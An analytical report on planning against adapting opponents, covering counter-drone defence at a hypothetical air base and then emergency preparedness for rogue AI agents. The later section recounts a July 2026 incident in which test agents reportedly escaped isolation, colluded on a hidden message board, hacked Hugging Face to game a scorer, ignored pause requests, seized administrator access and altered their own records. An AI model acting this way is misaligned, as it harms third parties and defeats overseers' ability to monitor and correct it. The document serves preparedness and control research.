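The hypothetical base can repair the damage from 20 drones a week and keep flying. If more get through, it loses aircraft faster than it can repair or replace them. The load-bearing assumption is therefore that jamming will stop at least 80 per cent of the drones launched at the base, every week for 26 weeks. This assumption is vulnerable because both armies in Ukraine already fly drones that jamming cannot stop.

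#### Signposts

The hit count is a poor signpost, because it passes 20 only in week 4. Some signs should appear earlier:

- Radar, cameras or microphones pick up a drone that emits no radio signal.
- A search team finds a cable spool or a strand of fibre in the wreckage.
- A drone flies into the jamming and holds its course to the target, which suggests machine-vision guidance.
- Another base reports any of these, or intelligence shows the opponent buying the parts.

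To detect the first sign, the base needs sensors that do not depend on radio. It also has to allow for error. If its radio receivers miss one ordinary drone in 100, two or more drones will seem silent by chance in about one week in four, and five or more in only about one week in 300. A sensible rule would have two levels. If two drones seemed silent in a week, the base would send a team to search the wreckage and put the depot on notice, which takes little effort. Finding a cable spool, or detecting five silent drones in a week, would trigger the branch.

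#### The branch and what follows it

When the branch starts, the base hangs nets over parked aircraft, sends some aircraft to other airfields, and brings in guns and interceptor drones. Patrols search the surrounding area for launch teams. The base keeps its jammers on because otherwise the opponent could return to cheap radio drones.

Suppose putting new defences in place takes two weeks. If the search team finds a spool at the end of week 2 and the commander acts on it, the defences are ready for week 5. If the commander waits for the hit count instead, they are not ready until week 7, and during weeks 5 and 6 about 125 drones get past the jammers and face few other defences.

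The plan also needs a sequel for each outcome. If damage stays below the limit for a month, the dispersed aircraft return. If it does not, the wing moves to a base farther away, which the staff should have chosen in advance.

#### The stock

The branch has to last until a better answer arrives. The number of interceptors needed is

(G − T) × D / h,

where G is the number of drones that get past the jammers each week, T is the number the base can tolerate, D is the number of weeks until the new answer arrives, and h is the chance that one interceptor hits. In the worst case all 100 drones have cables. If the new answer takes 12 weeks and an interceptor hits one time in four, the base needs (100 − 20) × 12 / 0.25, or 3,840 interceptors. Nets that stop half of the remaining drones would let the base tolerate 40 a week instead of 20, and the stock falls to 2,880.

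The result is very sensitive to delay. If the new answer takes 20 weeks and there are no nets, the base needs 6,400. But a large stock can become obsolete, as Ukraine's interceptors partly did when Russia fitted jet engines to its drones. It may be better to store enough for the first six weeks and contract in advance for weekly deliveries after that.

#### Who may release the reserve

Suppose the country also holds in reserve a secret counter-measure that works against cable drones. The base commander should be able to start the branch alone, since nets and dispersal reveal little. But using the reserve at one base reveals it to the opponent everywhere. By the timing rule described earlier, an owner should use a secret resource when today's stakes exceed the future value put at risk. A base commander sees all of today's stakes but only a small part of that future value, and so will tend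 to release the reserve too soon. The commander responsible for all the bases is better placed to make that decision.

That commander may be unreachable. Daniels (2026) argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an Atlantic Council report with funding from defence technology companies, that US forces should assume they will have poor or no connections in most future operations. The plan should therefore include a fallback, and agreeing on its thresholds beforehand matters more than the exact numbers. For example, the base commander could be authorised to release the reserve if more than 20 drones hit in one day and higher headquarters has not answered for six hours.

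The last part of the plan is shaping actions. The base can keep secret which drones it stops, and the government can try to restrict the opponent's supply of cable.

### Choosing a plan without knowing the odds

Nobody knows whether an opponent will need four weeks or four months to adapt. Popper calls this kind of problem deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts cannot assign reliable probabilities to the possibilities because they lack information or disagree about how to interpret their data. Prediction breaks down, he writes, "precisely when it is most needed". He warns that analysts who respond by building more detailed predictions can end up adding ever finer detail, which increases confidence without adding much accuracy and produces a model that fewer and fewer people understand.

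Robust planning instead means choosing a plan that does tolerably well in all the futures that seem plausible. The table gives invented total costs for the air base, defences plus damage, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Opponent does not adapt | Adapts after three months | Adapts after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammers only | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Jammers, signposts and a stock | 40 | 60 | 90 |
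| Full layered defence from the start | 75 | 80 | 85 |

Planners can compare the plans by regret, the difference between a plan's cost and that of the best plan for the same future. The jammers-only plan has a regret of zero if the opponent does not adapt, but 115 if the opponent adapts within a month. The full defence has a regret of at most 55, and the plan with a stock has a regret of at most 20. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose the plan with a stock.

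The table also shows how confident the planner must be that the opponent will not adapt before choosing jammers alone. Compared with the plan that includes a stock, jammers alone save 20 if the opponent does not adapt and cost an extra 40 if it adapts after three months. They are therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of no adaptation exceeds two-thirds. If adaptation would come within a month, that chance has to exceed 85 per cent. Few people who have followed the war in Ukraine would put the chance that high for a 26-week operation, so the staff can agree on the plan even if their forecasts differ.

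The method covers only the futures that somebody thought to include, and a planner can make almost any hedge look good by adding a bad enough future.

### Measuring recovery

The share of drones stopped should stay in the reports, but it can mislead, particularly as an average. The hypothetical base's jammers stop about 68 per cent of the drones over the first six weeks, but only 26 per cent in the sixth week.

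A better test of a counter-measure is how long its effect lasts. One way to measure this is the time until the threat regains half of what it lost. Without the jamming, 100 drones a week would have arrived, but in the first week only 11 did. The threat has regained half of what it lost when about 55 get through, which happens in week 6. Commanders should record this figure alongside the defender's reply time, measured from the first silent drone to a working answer. They should also record the defence's side effects, such as flights that the base cancelled because its aircraft were under nets.

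Recovery times are easy to miscalculate when some counter-measures have not failed yet. Suppose an army has fielded five. Three failed after 4, 6 and 8 weeks, and two are still working after 20 and 30. The average of the failures is six weeks, but this leaves out the two that have lasted longest. If the risk of failure is roughly constant over time, a better estimate is the total weeks in service divided by the number of failures, which is 68 / 3, or about 23 weeks. A planner who used six would buy replacements nearly four times as often as one who used 23. With only three failures, though, the true figure could be far from 23.

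### Exercises in which the opponent can change equipment

Many exercises end before an opponent would have had time to adapt. In the final exercise of the Air Command and Staff College course, students simulate two days of an air operation and then recommend changes to the commander. This is good practice in revising a plan, but an opponent that needs six weeks to build a new drone could not build one in that time. Organisers could skip ahead six weeks and give the opposing team a budget to redesign whatever failed.

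Equipment can also change within an exercise. West and colleagues describe a NATO electronic warfare exercise in which jamming cut the radio links of a unit's robotic vehicles. Overnight, technicians fitted communications modules that used other frequencies and an optical link that the jammers could not affect. They could do this because the vehicles were modular and they had permission to change them. Such an exercise lets the side doing the jamming learn, without combat losses, that its success may last only a day.

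A tabletop game can serve some of the same purposes. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial wargame to include robotic combat vehicles and the jamming that might defeat them. Teams played American and Russian forces of about company size in two games, a baseline and one with AI-enabled vehicles. Remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that were easier to exploit than those of crewed or fully autonomous vehicles. The players often used the remotely operated vehicles as bait.

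The discussions between operators and engineers changed how the players used the vehicles, and showed which limitations engineers should fix before commanders would accept the vehicles. Two games are far too few to measure how well the vehicles would fight. A third round, in which each side could spend money on new equipment after seeing the results, would have tested adaptation more directly.

The opposing team needs freedom, but within limits. If its members can invent any weapon they like, the defenders will learn nothing useful. A reasonable rule would limit them to parts the actual opponent can buy and to the time the scenario allows. Popper recommends making this kind of challenge a normal part of planning. A critic assigned to attack the plan from the first week is less disruptive than one who objects at the end.

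### Contracts and test rules that allow fast changes

Armies usually give soldiers more freedom to change tactics than to change equipment. West and colleagues observe that the Australian Army's command philosophy lets junior leaders decide how to carry out their orders, but does not let their units modify hardware or software as quickly as they can change tactics. Supply systems are built more for efficiency than agility, and purchasing cycles tend to be long.

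There are good reasons for the restrictions. Ukrainian soldiers got a fix within days by having volunteers retrain their drones' recognition software, but West and colleagues warn that such changes could bypass the usual quality checks. If every unit made its own arrangements, drones of the same type could have different software and no longer work together. West and colleagues propose a deployable support team that makes changes for the whole force, and rules that let authorised units change software within set limits. Air forces already do something similar when they update the threat libraries of their electronic warfare aircraft in or near a war zone.

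For the air base, bounded changes might mean that the jamming crew can load new frequencies immediately, while a change to the software that identifies targets has to pass a fixed set of recorded tests first. The staff can agree on those tests before the operation so that technicians don't have to settle the standard while drones are getting through.

Contracts matter as much. A government that buys 1,000 identical jammers gets a low price but may be left with several hundred that are useless once the opponent adapts. It could instead buy 600 and pay the manufacturer for the right to order the other 400 later, in whatever version works at the time. The contract should also specify who may alter the software and who owns the changes, because those questions held up Octopus. Both provisions cost money even if the opponent never adapts.

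Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set contracting targets of two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades to them, and three months for commercial technology such as drones and software. Three months would be much faster than past practice, but it is still about twice the six-week average for developing a counter-measure in Ukraine, and it covers only the time to sign the contract.

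### What governments have done in 2025 and 2026

The main American step was the creation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in August 2025 to lead the military's work against small drones. The task force replaced a joint office under the Army. Its director reports to the deputy secretary of defense and can approve up to $50 million for a single initiative. Hegseth also ordered a review after three years.

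These powers do more to shorten the defender's response time than to improve any one defence. A director who can approve a purchase without consulting several budget offices could take weeks off the cycle. Another problem, reflected in the word "interagency" in the name, is that drones over an American base also concern the police and the aviation authorities. Popper describes how separate agencies keep information and responsibility to themselves, and he would put less trust in any single organisation as problems get more complex. A task force that brings several agencies together may help, or it may become one more organisation to consult.

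Legal authority has also been a problem. US law lets the military act against drones over a domestic base only if the base carries out certain listed missions. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general warned in an advisory that unclear and inconsistent policies had left some installations unprotected. That month, the Pentagon also announced guidance that gives base commanders more freedom to respond, including beyond the perimeter fence. For a base like the hypothetical one, this could matter more than a better jammer, because a commander who has to ask a lawyer whether the base is covered will not start the branch on time.

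European governments have concentrated on building defences. The European Commission's defence roadmap of October 2025 includes a European Drone Defence Initiative. It is supposed to have an initial capability by the end of 2026 and be fully working by the end of 2027. A programme with fixed delivery dates risks delivering defences designed for the drones of 2025, unless its members can change the specification during development.

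Daniels, writing in August 2026 after looking at the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone programmes, concludes that military AI is still advancing faster than the authorities, testing practices and training that soldiers need to trust it. His recommendations include settling who is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life, getting soldiers' feedback to manufacturers faster, and testing systems in conditions that their training data did not cover. He takes John Deere and Tesla as models for the feedback because both use customers' experience to improve later versions. The comparison is limited because a tractor does not face an adversary who adapts to defeat it.

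### When to aim at elimination

Most defences against an adapting opponent contain the threat, keeping the damage tolerable for as long as the contest lasts. Sometimes it is better to try to end the contest. At the air base, police and patrols might catch every team launching drones if there are only five, all working from lorries, but catching five would bring only a pause if a factory in another country supplies an unlimited number of teams.

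Elimination is more promising when the campaign is quick and the opponent is small, relies on one design, cannot easily replace its people and has no refuge. But a failed attempt can leave the defender worse off. Suppose containment costs $20 million a month for two years, or $480 million, and an attempt at elimination costs $200 million. If the attempt fails, the defender still has to pay for containment, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 200 / 480, or about 42 per cent.

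Now suppose that the opponent also learns from a failed attempt, which makes containment 25 per cent more expensive. Containment after a failure then costs $600 million, and the chance of success needed to justify attempting elimination rises to about 53 per cent. A planner who forgets that survivors learn will therefore attempt elimination too often. The calculation leaves out deaths on both sides, which will often matter more than the money.

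Against a large state with its own factories, containment is usually the only realistic aim short of a peace settlement. Planners should therefore specify how much damage is tolerable. Otherwise, every drone that gets through will look like a failure, and commanders will be under pressure to spend whatever it takes to stop the last few.

### Is the extra preparation worth the money?

A sceptic could reply that armies have always faced opponents who adapt, and that competent officers revise their plans when something stops working. The British replaced their radar twice in the Bay of Biscay, and American aircrews went from diving turns to jamming pods, without any special theory of planning. On this view, a separate system of signposts and stocks mainly creates more staff work, and preparing for adaptations that never come takes money away from pilots and ammunition.

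By Trebbi and colleagues' rough estimate, the United States spent about $94 million for each casualty-causing bomb attack it prevented in Afghanistan. An army that prepares for many possible adaptations may still face one it did not prepare for. A late response can also be harmless, as the British found once Germany's submarine force was broken.

But other delays have been harmful, such as Britain's wait for a new aircraft radar in the winter of 1942–43 and Ukraine's shortage of fast interceptors in the summer of 2026. In both cases the opponent's answer was foreseeable, but the defender had not ordered a replacement in time.

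The sceptic's argument is strongest against large stocks and weakest against signposts. Sensors that can count silent drones, and an agreed rule for responding when they find them, are cheap compared with 3,840 interceptors, and they also help the commander see when the stock is unnecessary. Dewar's first two steps exclude most possible adaptations. For those that remain, the break-even probability is a fair test. If the staff believe that the opponent is unlikely to adapt before the operation ends, they should buy the jammers and spend the rest on something else. However, operations tend to last longer than their planners expect, which gives the opponent more time to adapt.

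## Emergency plans for AI agents outside human control

A software agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task on computers step by step. An attacker who uses up a one-way drone has to build another, but somebody can replace a software agent just by copying it, and a sufficiently capable agent might copy itself.

Suppose copies of an agent are running on 10,000 computers and defenders remove 99 per cent of them. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week. Removing 99.9 per cent gains the defenders only about three more days. To make the number fall steadily, they would have to remove more than half every day. Hardware limits this growth, because the most capable models need expensive specialised chips that most office computers lack.

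Agents also have no front line. One can run on a rented server in one country and interfere with a power station in another without the server's owner knowing. It depends on the same networks, data centres and electricity as hospitals, banks and the defenders. Jamming enemy drones also disrupts some friendly ones, but shutting down a network to stop an agent could do more harm than the agent would.

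There may also be no opponent to deter. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) defines loss of control as an event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, and it calls a system responsible for such an event a rogue AI. A rogue AI may act without a human motive, for example by pursuing an assigned task in a way that nobody wanted.

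### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

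The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without doing the work. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check the agents were worried about, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

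The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios and Forlini.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide that the evaluation can continue |
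| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI closes a known security gap and rebuilds the affected service, which erases the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its agents were responsible |

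On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI learned the truth: after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs, quarantined the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, and delayed its largest training runs. Axios reported in late August that OpenAI was still pausing some work and holding back its next model, Astra. OpenAI also plans to escalate security alerts faster and pause some activities when staff cannot quickly explain an alert, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

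#### How far the agents adapted

Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how the agents found another route after OpenAI rebuilt the service. OpenAI dates both events to the same day, so the agents adapted far faster than the six-week average in Ukraine. If the repair isolated the agents for at most one day and OpenAI's next effective response came 11 days later, the isolation worked for no more than a twelfth of that time.

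However, OpenAI had not designed the repair to stop the agents from communicating. The people in charge of the repair did not know how important the message board was, and erased it by accident. OpenAI did not notice what the agents were doing for the next 11 days, so it was not trying to stop them. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can quickly get around a general security repair, but much weaker evidence that they can get around a defence that people have built to stop them and are actively operating.

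The agents seem to have improved in two ways. During earlier training, the model was sometimes rewarded after using forbidden shortcuts, which can make it more likely to use them again. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents rose during one training run. In July, the agents could also improve without retraining, because each could read the others' discoveries on the board. Shivam says more than 50 agents found the new board within hours.

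The agents did not cooperate perfectly. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work. The agents also had unusually favourable conditions, since OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test and given some of them far more computing time to reason than its customers get.

The agents were running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs, so the incident does not show that agents can survive a determined attempt to shut them down. But switching off the programs may not be enough. Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, another OpenAI model found security material left behind by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access. Some agents had also altered the records of their own actions, which could mislead investigators.

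Anthropic and Meta were affected as well as OpenAI. In the weeks after the attack, both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND had already asked what the US government would do if such agents spread around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. RAND published the results that October.

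Between 11 and 14 people took part in each run, which lasted two hours and required no preparation. They played the president's senior advisers on the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were when the exercise was run.

In the first turn, participants learned that a huge cyberattack on the United States had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants had to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

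By the second turn, a week later, investigators had established that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve. Participants then had to reconsider their earlier advice.

#### Why attribution mattered most

The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

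Participants therefore wanted to be able to trace an attack quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The July 2026 incident suggests that attribution may take longer than the roughly one week it took in the scenario. OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the incident nine days later, on 20 July, even though it owned them and had records of their activity. A government investigating an unknown agent would start with less information.

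#### What the participants wanted

| Capability | Runs in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks | 4 |
| Targeted shutdown of vulnerable or infected machines | 4 |
| Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
| A channel to China for discussing a rogue AI | 4 |
| Ways to attack the agents | 4 |
| A plan for communicating with the public | 2 |
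| Communications that the agents have not compromised | 1 |

A targeted shutdown is difficult because the government would need to know which machines are in use and who can switch them off. Many robots come from foreign manufacturers. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an agent that controls a robot's software could ignore a command to stop. In two runs, participants also worried about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would attract hackers.

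Only one group raised the need for trusted communications, although most of the other proposals depend on them. Officials cannot coordinate a shutdown with companies, or a joint response with China, over a telephone network that the agents may control.

The groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about what civilians should do. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

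Above all, participants wanted a plan, written before a crisis, for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. Participants believed that the United States had not yet thought one through. They also wanted specialists who could study an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Because most of those specialists work for private companies, the government would probably need agreements with AI laboratories in advance.

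#### How much the exercise can tell planners

Four runs with 50 people in total are enough to collect ideas but not to rank them. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and the third run included just one. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That conclusion stems partly from the scenario, which assumes that the agents have spread around the world by the second turn. The exercise did not examine how likely this is. Because RAND wrote the second turn in advance, a good decision in the first turn could not slow the agents down, and the agents could not adapt to it.

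The exercise therefore did not test whether any of the proposed measures would work. In later runs, Smith and colleagues plan to give participants some of the capabilities they asked for, such as fast attribution, and to have them criticise prepared plans. Adding a team to play the agents, with realistic limits on how fast the agents can copy themselves, would make the exercise a better test.

### Three options for an AI that has already spread

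In the second turn, participants proposed attacks on the agents that ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise, examined three options at the extreme end of that range in a RAND paper of November 2025. Each could have a worldwide effect, and the United States might conceivably carry it out alone and at short notice.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

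A nuclear explosion in space produces a pulse of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. In principle, several such explosions could destroy the computers that an AI depends on. Vermeer finds that each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions.

The AI might still survive the pulse. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, so people could lose their electricity while the AI kept running on protected machines or restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would be better wherever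 possible.

#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown could stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating, but the internet has no central switch. Its traffic passes through more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Disrupting how networks direct traffic would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of which are outside the United States.

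The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to reach, because twelve organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would fail only about a day after those servers were shut down. The shutdown would also harm people more than an AI, because the naming system exists mainly for people's convenience and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

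Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and military operations.

#### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is a specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

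Defenders could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take over computers wherever it could. But the hunter needs enough freedom to keep up with an opponent that adapts. The more freedom it has, the harder it may be to control, and the defender could end up with two rogue AIs. Adding an off switch to the digital vermin would help people stop them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

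Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. In Luo's malware experiments, one variant eventually escaped the detector, which gives some reason for caution.

#### What follows from the paper

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, and that prevention is therefore the top priority. He deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to individual data centres. His conclusion does not apply to smaller incidents, where such measures may be enough. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026 because it knew where they were running.

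His other main conclusion is that if governments and companies agreed on their roles before a crisis, they could use many local measures at once, which would probably do less damage than a single global one. He considered only actions that one country could take immediately, because it is too late to negotiate once the crisis has begun.

### What governments and companies can prepare

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Containment needs to be fast, because it may fail once an AI has gained control of significant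 resources.

OpenAI's experience a year later supports this advice. In assumption-based planning terms, the load-bearing assumption was that the agents would remain isolated. A signpost appeared in late May, when agents reached the internet without permission, but OpenAI did not stop the tests. Another appeared on 27 June, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

A simple calculation can help to set the threshold for halting an evaluation after an alert. Suppose that a halt costs $1 million in lost time and a break-in at another company costs $100 million. If a halt would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1 per cent, so staff who wait until they are fairly sure will wait too long. Frequent false alarms are also harmful, however, because people begin to ignore alerts.

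A threshold also requires a common definition. The term *loss of control* appears in a California law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers still lack a shared and actionable understanding of it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of severity, each with its own scenarios, so that the response is proportionate. Under a scheme like this, an agent that reaches the internet during a test would call for a halt and an investigation, not for shutting down a country's networks.

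CNAS (2025) recommends that the US federal government build the capacity to detect new AI risks, adapt its policies quickly, and respond to incidents. It describes the government's AI Action Plan as a good foundation, but one that does not settle who has the authority to act.

#### Working with China and other countries

A channel to China would be more useful if China had made its own preparations. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A Chinese standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide suggests that Chinese officials would at least recognise the problem, though it does not commit China to sharing information. The two governments would still have to decide what to tell each other, since details of a rogue agent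 could reveal what a country's best AI can do.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests using existing organisations. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Such arrangements do not require a new treaty, so they could be ready sooner.

#### Resilience or prevention

Vermeer puts prevention first, but two other RAND papers put more weight on withstanding whatever happens. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They fear that states will take dangerous risks if they believe the first to build AGI will permanently dominate its rivals. Their strategy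 is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an opponent's fast-changing military AI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. A country's advantage then depends on the benefit left after it has paid for the accidents. If AI brings one country $100 billion a year and accidents cost it $40 billion, it gains less than a country that earns $80 billion and loses $10 billion. Jackson suggests that a country that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could overtake the leader. He wants individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and local governments to prepare, as well as national governments. In a Deloitte survey of companies already using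 AI, only one in five said it had mature rules for managing autonomous agents.

Prevention and resilience compete for money, but they fail in different ways. Prevention has to work at every developer, including those in other countries, and OpenAI expects many other models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Resilience does not depend on the developers, but it cannot make up for every loss. A backup helps only if the agent cannot reach it, and a water company that keeps its backup controls on the same network as its main ones may lose both to the agent.

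Resilience is also easier to justify to people who doubt that AI will ever escape human control. A hunter/killer AI is useful mainly if there is a rogue AI to hunt, but a hospital that can work for a week without its network can better withstand an escaped agent, a criminal gang or a broken cable. Its managers can also test this on a quiet weekend.
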